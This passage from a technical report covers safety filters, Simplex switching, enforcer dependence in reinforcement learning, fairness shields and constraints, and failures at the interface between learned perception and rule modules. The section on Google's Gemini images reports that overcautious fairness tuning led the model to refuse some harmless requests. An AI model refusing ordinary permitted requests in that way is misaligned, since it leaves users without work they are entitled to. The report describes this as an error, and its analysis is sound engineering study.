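When a command has several components, the filter looks for the allowed command closest to the proposed one. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly, and with a single constraint there is even a direct formula. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, apply it to a robot whose command $u$ is its velocity. If $g$ is the direction in which $h$ grows fastest (the gradient of $h$), the filter accepts every command with $g \cdot u \ge -\alpha h$ and changes any other command to

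$$u_{\text{safe}} = u + \frac{-\alpha h - g \cdot u}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

For example, suppose a robot is half a metre west of an obstacle, $\alpha = 1$, and its policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s east and 1 m/s north. The filter halves the eastward speed to 0.5 m/s and keeps the northward speed, so the robot slides past the obstacle instead of stopping.

Ames and colleagues developed their version with cruise control in mind, where the driver's chosen speed can conflict with a safe distance to the car in front. They make the distance a hard constraint and the chosen speed a soft one, so the optimiser departs from the chosen speed when the two conflict.

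The mathematics also assumes that the controller corrects its command continuously, but real controllers correct it at intervals. Yang and colleagues prove that $h$ can then dip below zero, by an amount that shrinks as the intervals get shorter. They consider intervals of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough for training in simulation.

The hardest part is usually finding $h$. School physics is enough for a car on a straight road but not for a walking robot with dozens of joints. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states that the standard numerical method for computing the largest safe set doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. For larger systems, researchers often train a neural network to approximate the answer. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for instance, searches for the nearest action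 that a trained network rates as safe, and uses a trained fallback policy if it finds none. This approach makes filters available for many more machines, but it removes much of the reason for having a separate rule module, because nobody can check the learned barrier the way they can check $d - v^2/(2a)$.

### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, credit to Sha and others, is older than the current wave of neural controllers. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts, its original purpose was to let engineers test and upgrade complex controllers on safety-critical systems while those systems were running. It has three parts:

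- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, which today is often a neural network
- a simple controller that engineers have verified, which performs less well
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses it with a reinforcement-learning controller that follows a path.

The monitor must hand over control while the verified controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this boundary using two sets of states. Admissible states break no safety constraint. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the verified controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 15 m/s is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because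 the car can't stop in time.

A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move before the next check. Suppose the car's verified controller brakes fully at 6 m/s², so the recoverable states are those with $h \ge 0$. Suppose also that the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Between two checks, a car at 15 m/s could travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 m/s, which lengthens its stopping distance to 19.5 metres. The monitor therefore has to hand over at about 21 metres instead of 18.75.

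For most machines, no one can write the recoverable set as a short formula. Engineers then have several options:

- They can compute it in advance, often for a simplified model of the machine. This makes the check fast, but the set usually leaves out some states that are in fact recoverable, so the monitor hands over too early.
- They can compute where the machine could go next. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor works out every position that a car could reach and switches if any of them touches an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach.
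- They can simulate the verified controller. Before each step, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, simulates the verified controller from there, and allows the action only if the simulation ends safely.

Oh and colleagues compared two kinds of monitor on a small simulated car that had to stay inside a walled area and, in one of two tasks, also avoid pillars. The first monitor simulated the fallback until the car stopped, and no violations occurred in either task over five training runs each. The second used a trained network to predict whether the proposed action was safe, and some violations occurred. The fallback was a trained network in both cases, but the first monitor could rely on it because the simulation checked at every step that the fallback would stop the car in time. This check requires a simulator that matches the real machine and enough computing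 power to run it between steps.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off between computing time and excessive caution across current switching methods. It concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers can characterise the recoverable region. Having several fallback controllers can enlarge that region. For example, a car that can brake or swerve can recover from more states than one that can only brake.

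In the traditional design, the verified controller kept control permanently once it took over. That is acceptable for a test flight but not for a delivery robot that has to finish its round. Phan and colleagues added rules for returning control to the neural network and a way to retrain it after each takeover, and tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The condition for returning control should be stricter than the one for taking it away, because otherwise the two controllers may alternate at every step.

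Simplex is cruder than a barrier filter. At the boundary, it switches the car from the network's command to full braking, whereas the filter would have started slowing the car gently some distance earlier. Its advantage is that the monitor can be simple, because it only has to detect when to switch and doesn't compute a corrected command.

Mixing the two controllers' commands gives up the guarantee, just as mixing two policies does in BlendRL. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) combines a learned steering command with one from a model-based controller, giving the learned command a weight of about 92%. The combined command always stayed within the steering limit of 0.4 radians. But if the network steers fully in the wrong direction and the model-based controller steers fully the opposite way, the combined command still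 steers 0.34 radians in the wrong direction. Tatari found that blending softened failures outside the training conditions but did not prevent them, and recommends a true constrained filter as the next step.

### Training with the enforcer on or off

A team that uses reinforcement learning also has to decide whether the enforcer should be active while the policy learns. If it is off, the policy learns from its crashes, which is tolerable only in simulation. If the team adds the enforcer after training, the policy may keep proposing actions that the enforcer blocks. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this conflict made the machine oscillate.

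If the enforcer is on during training, the policy may come to rely on it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe how this happens with a shield that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. If the safe action earns a reward and the learning program credits it to the policy's original proposal, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing the dangerous action again. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalizing the policy for each corrected proposal, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of dangerous actions. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

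Yang and colleagues measured the size of the effect. They trained policies to steer a simulated robot to a goal past randomly placed obstacles, with and without a barrier filter, and with and without a penalty for proposing commands that the filter would change. They then tested them in 1,000 new environments:

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
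| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse on its own than the one trained with no protection, presumably because it had never experienced a collision. Adding the penalty removed most of its dependence on the filter. The penalty alone did almost as well as the combination (91.9% versus 92.7%), and with 1,000 tests that difference could easily be chance. The gap was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion and trained for them, with 87.6% for the penalty alone and 91.7% for the combination.

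Yang and colleagues take these results as a reason to remove the filter after training, because a humanoid robot has noisy sensors and little spare computing power. Their robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high without a filter, while a policy trained in the ordinary way stumbled on them. In the navigation test, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, which is a strong reason to keep it on a machine that could injure someone.

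An older and larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), also found dependence. The researchers trained 880 agents with four kinds of enforcer, two learning algorithms and several ways of including the enforcer in training. They concluded that training with an enforcer always carries a risk of dependence. Of the four kinds, a Simplex switch with a safe set defined in advance helped learning most. They also tried to reproduce published comparisons between safe and ordinary reinforcement learning, and found that in some, the safe method had easier starting positions or more careful tuning. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

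A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters much less if the filter stays on. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained and used with the same perfect filter can, in the long run, perform as well as the best policy that never breaks the constraint. The policy doesn't need to know the filter exists. In their experiments with the simulated car, filtered training matched or beat two common alternatives on the final score. In the task that rewarded fast driving near a wall, the policy also learned faster with the simulation-based filter, probably because it wasted no time on crashes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) likewise notes that training with a filter tends to need less data.

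In this proof, a perfect filter prevents every violation and never blocks a safe action. Such a filter is possible when the requirement is absolute and the machine can meet it. If the requirement permits some probability of harm, the result of Heck and colleagues means that a perfect filter may not exist, so the proof doesn't cover the taxiing robot. An overcautious filter can also reduce performance, for example by blocking the only fast route.

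Two designs from autumn 2026 keep the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* treats using one filter for both training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward, so the policy learns only the task while the filter handles safety. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested removing the enforcer and its penalty from three simulated control tasks. Without them, the controllers needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many updates, and two of the three systems strayed much further from their targets. Because both were removed at once, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

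For most safety-critical systems, the evidence favours training the policy with both the filter and a penalty for relying on it, then keeping the filter on after training. The team should still test the policy with the filter off, as Hamilton and colleagues did with every agent, because a filter can crash or receive bad input. For the policy trained without the penalty in the navigation experiment, losing the filter would have raised the failure rate from about 1% to 61%.

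## Adding fairness constraints to a learned decision

A shield can block a left turn because that turn alone may take the aircraft off the taxiway. Fairness is harder to enforce this way because most definitions of it, like the bank's rule of equal approval rates, compare whole groups, so no single decision violates them.

Chance alone can also produce a gap between groups. Suppose a bank approves every applicant with a probability of 50%, whatever their group, and handles 50 applicants from each of two groups. The two approval rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points in about 27% of batches. Small numbers can also put a target out of reach. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, give the example of a target acceptance rate between 60% and 70%. After four candidates the rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so no controller could meet the target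 yet. A designer therefore has to choose a measurement period and a tolerated gap as well as a definition of fairness.

### Three definitions and their conflict

Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, survey the definitions in use. Three of them matter most here:

- Demographic parity (equal selection rates) takes no account of who is qualified.
- Equal error rates (also called equalized odds) require the same selection rate among people with the same true outcome. Applicants who would repay a loan must have the same chance of approval in each group, and so must those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the people who would repay.
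- Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group.

A single decision can violate counterfactual fairness, unlike fairness constraints on rates. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person in another group. Estimating it requires a causal model, because being in a different group might also have changed the person's school or income.

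These definitions conflict. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 40 of 100 in group B, and that a bank approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 73% |

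The error rates are equal, but the approval rates aren't. The last row also differs between the groups, which violates a fourth definition, predictive parity. Kestel and Kern cite a 2017 result by Chouldechova that equal error rates and predictive parity can't both hold unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same true repayment rate. Even perfect predictions wouldn't produce demographic parity, because the bank would then approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A bank that tossed a coin for each applicant would achieve demographic parity and equal error rates, but its decisions would be useless.

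Quotas can conflict with treating similar people alike. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes a selection in which half the places must go to a small group. If there are 40 places, 20 applicants from group A and 100 equally able applicants from group B, everyone in group A gets a place, but only one in five people in group B does. More accurate networks and better rule modules can't remove these conflicts, so someone has to choose which definition of fairness applies before engineers can write a constraint.

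### Separate cutoffs for each group

The simplest method changes only the cutoff that turns the network's scores into decisions. In 2016, Hardt and others published a widely cited method for correcting a classifier after training. As Kestel and Kern describe it, an optimiser makes the smallest adjustment that achieves equal opportunity or equal error rates.

Suppose a cutoff of 600 points approves 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay but only 65% of those in group B. Lowering the cutoff for group B to 570 might raise its rate to 80%, which would give equal opportunity. Equal error rates also require the two groups to have the same approval rate among applicants who would default, and a single cutoff per group usually can't match both rates. The bank would then have to decide some cases at random.

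This approach suits a bank that buys its network from another company and can't retrain it. However, the cutoffs come from past data, and the next batch of applicants will differ from that data by chance, and possibly systematically if the applicants have changed. The bank also needs to know who would have repaid, but it never finds this out for people it rejects. Demographic parity avoids that problem because it counts only approvals. As described earlier, a bank that waits for a complete batch can equalise approval rates almost exactly.

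### Fairness formulas in training

Another option is to put the fairness rule into the network's training. Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, did this with a Logic Tensor Network, a framework that converts logical formulas into numbers that training can increase. With $D(x)$ as the network's probability of a positive outcome for person $x$, they used three formulas:

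1. For every person whose true outcome was positive, $D(x)$.
2. For every person whose true outcome was negative, not $D(x)$.
3. For every person $x$ and their counterfactual $x'$, $D(x) \leftrightarrow D(x')$.

Each formula has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The framework computes "if $u$ then $v$" as $1 - u + uv$, and "and" as multiplication. Suppose the network gives a woman a 0.4 probability of a high income and her male counterfactual 0.9. If the double arrow means implication in both directions, the third formula is 0.46 × 0.96 ≈ 0.44 true for her. Training raises the average degree of truth over all people and formulas. Even two identical predictions of 0.5 make the formula only 0.56 true, so training also favors confident predictions. Heilmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which the results depended heavily on how researchers translated logic into arithmetic.

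The tests used three standard datasets. Adult contains 48,842 census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants and is used for predicting rearrest within two years. The law school data cover applicants' grades and test scores and are used for predicting a numerical score. The protected attribute is race in COMPAS and gender in the other two. Unfairness in the table is the average squared difference between the predictions for a person and for their counterfactual. The last column shows results for an ordinary network that received the counterfactuals as extra training data, with no formulas.

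| | Accuracy formulas only | Plus fairness formula | Plus a formula per subgroup instead | Extra data, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, unfairness | 0.160 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| Adult, accuracy | 78.2% | 75.8% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| COMPAS, unfairness | 0.156 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 67.1% | 67.5% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Law school, unfairness | 0.096 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
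| Law school, prediction error | 0.767 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.771 |

The formulas clearly reduced unfairness but didn't eliminate it, and accuracy was usually lower than with the extra data alone. If the Adult network gave only yes-or-no answers, an unfairness of 0.055 would mean that 5.5% of people would get a different answer if their gender were different.

An average can also hide uneven effects. On the Adult data, the general fairness formula helped white men most and made predictions slightly less fair for women in the "other" ethnic category. Separate formulas for each combination of gender and race mostly prevented this. Heilmann and colleagues also added formulas to discourage the network from using other traits that people can't change. On the COMPAS data, a formula that made age irrelevant for Black defendants cut unfairness from 0.047 to 0.032, but accuracy fell from 67.5% to 64.5%.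 The network also became more sensitive to other features, especially the number of prior offences.

Another neural network estimated the counterfactuals from the data and a partial diagram of what causes what. The third formula therefore compares each real person with an estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, training enforces the wrong equality. The main test used estimates from the same network, and Heilmann and colleagues acknowledge that methods tend to do better on counterfactuals from their own generator. The most informative comparison is therefore with the last column, where the ordinary network used the same counterfactuals.

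It isn't clear that the logic itself improves the result. Kestel and Kern trained a network to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, then fine-tuned it with either a logical formula or an ordinary penalty for the same purpose. Their counterfactual changed only the person's recorded race. The gap in positive predictions between racial groups fell from 13.0 percentage points to 8.8 with the formula and 9.1 with the penalty, while accuracy stayed at about 79%. Kestel and Kern see logic's advantage as convenience, because a user can add another rule without working out new statistics. They also note that Logic Tensor Networks can't guarantee that a trained network satisfies its formulas.

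### Shields that count decisions

A fairness shield keeps a running count of decisions and changes some of them so that the totals meet a fairness requirement. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a company hiring a customer service team in a bilingual country. The numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 10% of the team's size. The company must decide on each candidate before seeing the next. For each candidate, the shield receives the language group, the network's recommendation and a penalty for overruling it. The penalty could be high for an obviously strong or weak candidate and low for a borderline one.

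The software computes the shield backwards from the end of the period. For demographic parity, it needs only four counts: how many people from each group have applied, and how many of them the shield has accepted. Every final set of counts has a cost of zero if the gap is within the limit and an infinite cost otherwise. For an earlier history $\tau$, the lowest expected future cost is

$$v(\tau) = \sum_x \theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(\tau, \text{keep}),\; v(\tau, \text{change}) + c\,\}$$

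Here $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next applicant and recommendation are $x$, and $c$ is the penalty for changing that recommendation. The shield makes the choice with the lower penalty. It never takes a path to an unfair total, because every such path has an infinite penalty.

Suppose the acceptance rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 10 percentage points over 100 applicants, and one decision remains. So far, 30 of 50 applicants from A and 24 of 49 from B have been accepted, a gap of about 11 points. Whatever the network recommends, the shield must accept the last applicant if they are from B, which gives rates of 60% and 50%, and reject them if they are from A, which gives 58.8% and 49.0%. The shield therefore meets its hard constraint on group rates by deciding this case purely on group membership, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Planning ahead makes such cases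 less common but can't rule them out.

Cano and colleagues simulated runs with classifiers trained on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the permitted gap in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With the shield, they never exceeded it. When the gap was limited to 10 percentage points, the average accuracy loss stayed below 9% for demographic parity, but ranged from under 2% to about 60% for equal opportunity.

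A fairness shield's guarantee is in one respect stronger than a safety shield's, which depends on a correct model of how the machine moves. The fairness shield counts its own decisions, so a wrong forecast of future applicants only makes it overrule the network more often than necessary.

The guarantee applies at the end of one period, and fair periods can add up to an unfair total. Consider two months at a bank:

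| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| January | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| February | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both months | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Each month has perfect parity, yet the combined gap is 48 points because most applicants from group A applied when approval was easy. Cano and colleagues tested three ways to keep the running total fair over ten periods of 50 decisions. Reusing the same shield in each period kept demographic parity in 96% of runs. Keeping each group's approval rate within a fixed band did so in only 83%, partly because that shield stops intervening when too few people from one group apply. Recomputing the shield each period, with the past totals included, kept parity in every run, but this method has a formal guarantee only if enough people from both groups apply.

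Recomputing lets one period make up for another. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on these shields, gives an example with periods of 1,000 decisions. If the acceptance rates in the first period are 50% for group A and 35% for group B, the shield would allow rates of 50% and 72% in the next. If both groups apply in equal numbers each time, the gap over the two periods is only 3.5 points, but the people who benefit in the second period aren't the ones who lost out in the first.

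The energy shields that Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner presented in June 2026 intervene more gradually. Their basic example is a website that shows each visitor an advert from one of two companies. The shield reverses choices at random, with a probability that grows as a company's share of the adverts so far moves away from a chosen point. If the website's program picks company A 30% of the time and the target is 50%, the shield has to reverse about 29% of the choices for company B once company A's share reaches the target. That changes 20% of all decisions (0.29 × 0.70), which raises company A's share from 30% to 50%.

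In the long run, the share converges to the target with probability 1, provided the program's own rate stays the same. In the short run, the shield offers only a high probability that the share will stay within a wider band. The general formula for this is very cautious. For a band from 40% to 60% around a target of 50%, the formula gives a chance below 5% of being outside the band at a given moment only after about 11,800 decisions. The software gets tighter figures by calculating the early decisions exactly.

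The same method works for two groups with separate approval rates. In tests with 500 people per run, energy shields changed about 25 decisions and left an average gap of 2.6 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. The recomputed shields from 2024 changed only about 6 decisions but left a gap of 7.2 points, because they let the gap stay near the permitted limit of 15 points. An organisation that only has to meet a legal limit would probably prefer fewer changes.

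Three of these six methods impose a hard constraint, each within limits:

| Method | Is the constraint hard? |
|---|---|
| Cutoffs from past data | No, a new batch can differ |
| Cutoffs over a complete batch | Yes for approval rates, apart from rounding and ties |
| Fairness formulas in training | No |
| Shield for one fixed period | Yes, at the end of the period |
| Shield recomputed each period | Yes, if enough people from each group apply |
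| Energy shield | No, high probability in the short run and convergence in the long run |

Even the hard constraints cover only the decisions the module makes and the groups it has on record. The next two examples show how a system can meet such a constraint and still be very unfair.

### Two fair filters and an unfair result

Suppose a lender approves applicants only if a network predicts they will repay and a rule module verifies that their savings cover three months of payments.

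| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the network | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the savings rule | 50 | 50 |
| Pass both | 50 | 0 |

In group A, the same 50 people pass both filters. In group B, the 50 people who pass the network all fail the savings rule, and the other 50 pass the rule but fail the network. Each filter satisfies demographic parity, but the final approval rates are 50% and 0%. An auditor who tested the filters separately would find no problem with either. When two filters each pass half of a group of 100, anywhere from 0 to 50 people can pass both, so the separate pass rates don't determine how many are approved.

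Dwork and Ilvento study this problem, including the case of a student who needs both a college place and enough financial aid to attend. They prove that classifiers can form an unfair system even if each is individually fair, meaning that it gives similar people similar chances. This can happen even when the classifiers don't interact. Suppose that everyone in group B has a 75% chance of getting into any given college, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups have an average acceptance rate of 75% at each college. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of group B gets at least one offer, but only 87.5% of group A does.

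Correcting one group's rate can also hide harm to a smaller group within it. In another of their examples, companies selling household goods outbid a job advertiser for the attention of new mothers. The job advertiser notices that too few women see its advert and bids more for women in general. If there are 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of the women are new mothers, the advert might reach 50 men and 50 women but none of the new mothers. The advertiser may not even be allowed to collect the data that would reveal this.

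Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing each component separately can't show whether the whole system is fair. For competing adverts, they propose randomly choosing an advertiser for the slot, then running that advertiser's fair classifier. This preserves fairness but fills fewer slots.

The lender should measure parity after the last filter, and could put a shield there to enforce it. If the shield can only reject people, it can achieve parity only by rejecting all 50 successful As as well. To approve any As and still achieve parity, it has to approve Bs who failed the repayment prediction or the savings rule. If the savings rule is a hard constraint, the only Bs it can approve are the 50 who have enough savings but whom the network predicts will default.

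### When a network guesses the group

Cano and colleagues' shields take each person's group as an input. If nobody has recorded the group, an organisation might use a network to infer it, for example from names or photographs. The fairness rule then equalises rates across the inferred groups.

Suppose that 100 As and 100 Bs apply and the network reads 20 of the Bs as As. The rule module sees 120 apparent As and 80 apparent Bs. It selects half of each, so 60 and 40 people, and reports perfect parity. The true rates depend on what happens to the 20 misread Bs:

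| Misread Bs selected | True rate for A | True rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| All 20 | 40% | 60% |

A lender normally picks the people with the highest scores within each apparent group. The lender may therefore select none of the misread Bs if they score lower than the real As, leaving a true gap of 20 points. In this set-up, the hidden gap can be as large as the share of Bs that the network misreads, so an error rate of 5% could hide a gap of 5 points. If the rule instead picked people at random within each apparent group, the errors would roughly cancel out.

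The reported rates can't reveal the mistake, because the rule module calculates them from the same wrong labels. The organisation would need a sample of people whose group it knows from a reliable source, such as their own answers. It could then compare the true selection rates in that sample. Knowing the network's error rate isn't enough, since the three rows of the table have the same error rate and very different results.

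### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app applied a fairness aim in the wrong context. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that Gemini showed racially diverse people when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white people to images of the US Founding Fathers. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped the app from generating images of people and published an explanation the next day.

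Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog might not want to see only one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning didn't account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people, and the model became much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests.

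Raghavan names the underlying image model, Imagen 2, but doesn't explain what "tuned" means. Google could have retrained a model, rewritten users' requests before they reached it, or filtered the results. He also doesn't say how often the errors occurred or what tests Google ran before the launch. His post therefore gives no basis for blaming the failure on a symbolic rule or a particular module.

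The aim makes sense when applied across many images. If 1,000 users ask for a football player, the results should include people of different ethnicities. For a historical request, the period largely determines who should appear, and Raghavan says that Gemini should follow requests for specific people or historical settings accurately. To enforce this aim with a separate rule module, a designer would need an interface that tells the module whether the request already determines who should appear. A network would probably have to judge that from the user's words, and the module would misapply the rule when the network judged wrongly.

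## Specifying what passes between the modules

When a lender's network misclassifies applicants' groups, the rule module can report perfect parity even though the result is unfair. Safety rules have the same weakness. An engineer may have a proof for the rules and an excellent test score for the network but still know little about how the two behave together.

### What each module's evidence covers

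The proof behind a shield shows that if the reported state is true, the action is safe or carries no more than the permitted risk. Scarbro and colleagues, for example, prove their risk bound for a system with perfect perception, in which the state estimate always matches the true state. A camera-guided robot's estimate may be wrong.

The network's test supports a different statement, that the report is usually true. Neither piece of evidence covers the action that the controller takes on a false report. In symbols,

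$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{true report})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true report}) + P(\text{false report})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{false report})$$

The proof limits the chance of harm after a true report, and the test estimates how often reports are false, but neither gives the chance of harm after a false report. Suppose that 99% of reports are true and that the proof limits the chance of harm after a true report to 0.1%. If false reports never lead to harm, the total risk is at most about 0.1%. If they always do, it can reach about 1.1%. Finding where the system lies in that range requires running the rules on the network's actual mistakes.

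*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls its driving policy provably safe, meaning that the car won't cause an accident for which it is to blame, but lists sensing mistakes among the things that could still cause one. Its target is one such accident per billion hours of driving, so perception has to be extremely reliable too.

Engineers normally specify what each component guarantees and check that the guarantees are compatible. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) point out in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that specifications are hard to obtain for learned components. But they also note that software engineers have always had to deal with weak or wrong specifications and unexpected interactions between components, so some existing remedies may also work for learned components.

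### A braking rule that is never broken

The braking rule from the section on barrier functions requires the gap to an obstacle to be at least the stopping distance, which is 18.75 metres for a car doing 15 m/s with brakes that manage 6 m/s². Take a controller that brakes fully as soon as the reported gap shrinks to that distance, and a network that overestimates every gap by 7 metres. The car then starts braking when the obstacle is really 11.75 metres away:

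| | True gap (m) | Reported gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking starts | 11.75 | 18.75 | 15.0 | 18.75 |
| 6 metres later | 5.75 | 12.75 | 12.4 | 12.75 |
| Impact | 0 | 7.00 | 9.2 | 7.00 |

The reported gap equals the stopping distance in every row, so the car never breaks the rule on the reported values, but it still hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Someone who checked only the rule module's log would find nothing wrong.

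The impact speed doesn't depend on how fast the car was going at first, provided it was going faster than that. An overestimate of $e$ metres allows an impact at up to

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2ae}$$

where $a$ is the braking strength. With these brakes, even 1 metre of error allows an impact at 3.5 m/s. Underestimating the gap by 7 metres only makes the car stop 7 metres early. A network that makes both errors equally often has an average error of zero, so a specification for the gap needs a separate limit on overestimates.

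The simplest remedy is to subtract a margin from the reported gap. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. In their simplified example, the safety distance includes margins for perception errors, control errors and delays. They say that no current perception system can always meet a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre". Any fixed margin will therefore sometimes be too small.

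### Why failure rates don't multiply

Suppose the network misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, the rule module also fails once in 1,000, and an accident requires both to fail. The chance that both fail in the same encounter is one in a million only if the failures are independent.

The multiplication assumes that the rule module observes the road independently, but the module receives only the network's output. When the network misses the pedestrian, the rule module gets a description of an empty road and correctly allows the car to drive on. It catches none of these misses, so the true rate is near one in 1,000. Faults in the rule module add to that rate.

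A second network would be a real observer, but networks tend to fail on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...*, trained networks to classify small images, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. For two networks that each fail with probability $p$, a correlation of $\rho$ gives

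$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Second check | Chance that a pedestrian gets past both, if each fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Network with error correlation 0.60 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Rule that reads the first network's output | 1 in 1,000 |

The experiments are old and used small academic datasets, so 0.60 may not apply to a modern car. But the product is roughly right only if the correlation is tiny. Even at 0.01, the two networks would both fail about 11 times as often as the product implies. Gottschalk and colleagues could train the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, to simulate different sensors, helped more than training them separately, but not enough.

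Werling and colleagues describe a design where multiplying failure rates is more reasonable. A camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar each feed their own detector and safety check, and the car brakes if at least two of the three channels send a brake signal. In their example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If the failures are independent, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Demonstrating a similar failure rate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, so assuming independence reduces the test data needed by a factor of 100.

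That saving depends on the assumption being true. Werling and colleagues give rain as an example of a shared cause. It shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to come when the car needs more room to stop. They train the three detectors on separate datasets to limit shared causes of error. Their example leaves out errors in estimating the lane and the car's own speed, which could affect all three safety checks.

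*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out which learned outputs a safety module may use. The safety module has its own obstacle detector, which applies plain geometry to lidar data and brakes if the network has missed an obstacle. Under the paper's assumptions, a miss by the network alone can't cause a collision. The paper proves that this guarantee fails if the safety module reads the output of an earlier step that also feeds the network's detector, because a fault in that step can blind both detectors. For example, suppose such a fault has made the network miss an obstacle. If the fault also blinds the safety module half the time, and an obstacle missed by both causes an accident half the time, the risk of an accident rises from zero to 25%.

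Bansal and colleagues let the safety module read the network's lane markings because the obstacle detector doesn't use them. The module then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, so assuming that the lanes are right doesn't weaken the guarantee. This seems too generous, because a half-second lane error that might otherwise be harmless could stop the car from braking for a parked lorry. The paper also uses "independent" to mean only that neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. Both rely on the same cameras and lidar, and low sun could spoil both outputs at once.

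### How interfaces fail

Most interface failures fall into one of six classes. Each class leaves a different trace in the logs if they include what passed between the modules as well as the final command.

| Class | What goes wrong | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong symbol | The network reports a state that isn't the true one | The command is right for the reported state and wrong for the true one |
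| Missing category | No label or rule fits the case | The object ends up under "other" or switches between labels that are all wrong |
| Lost history | The rules get the present state without what came before | A steadily moving object seems to stop or start afresh |
| Lost confidence | A guess arrives looking like a fact | The rules act the same way at 51% and at 99% |
| Late message | The report was true when the network made it | Reported positions trail the true ones by speed times delay |
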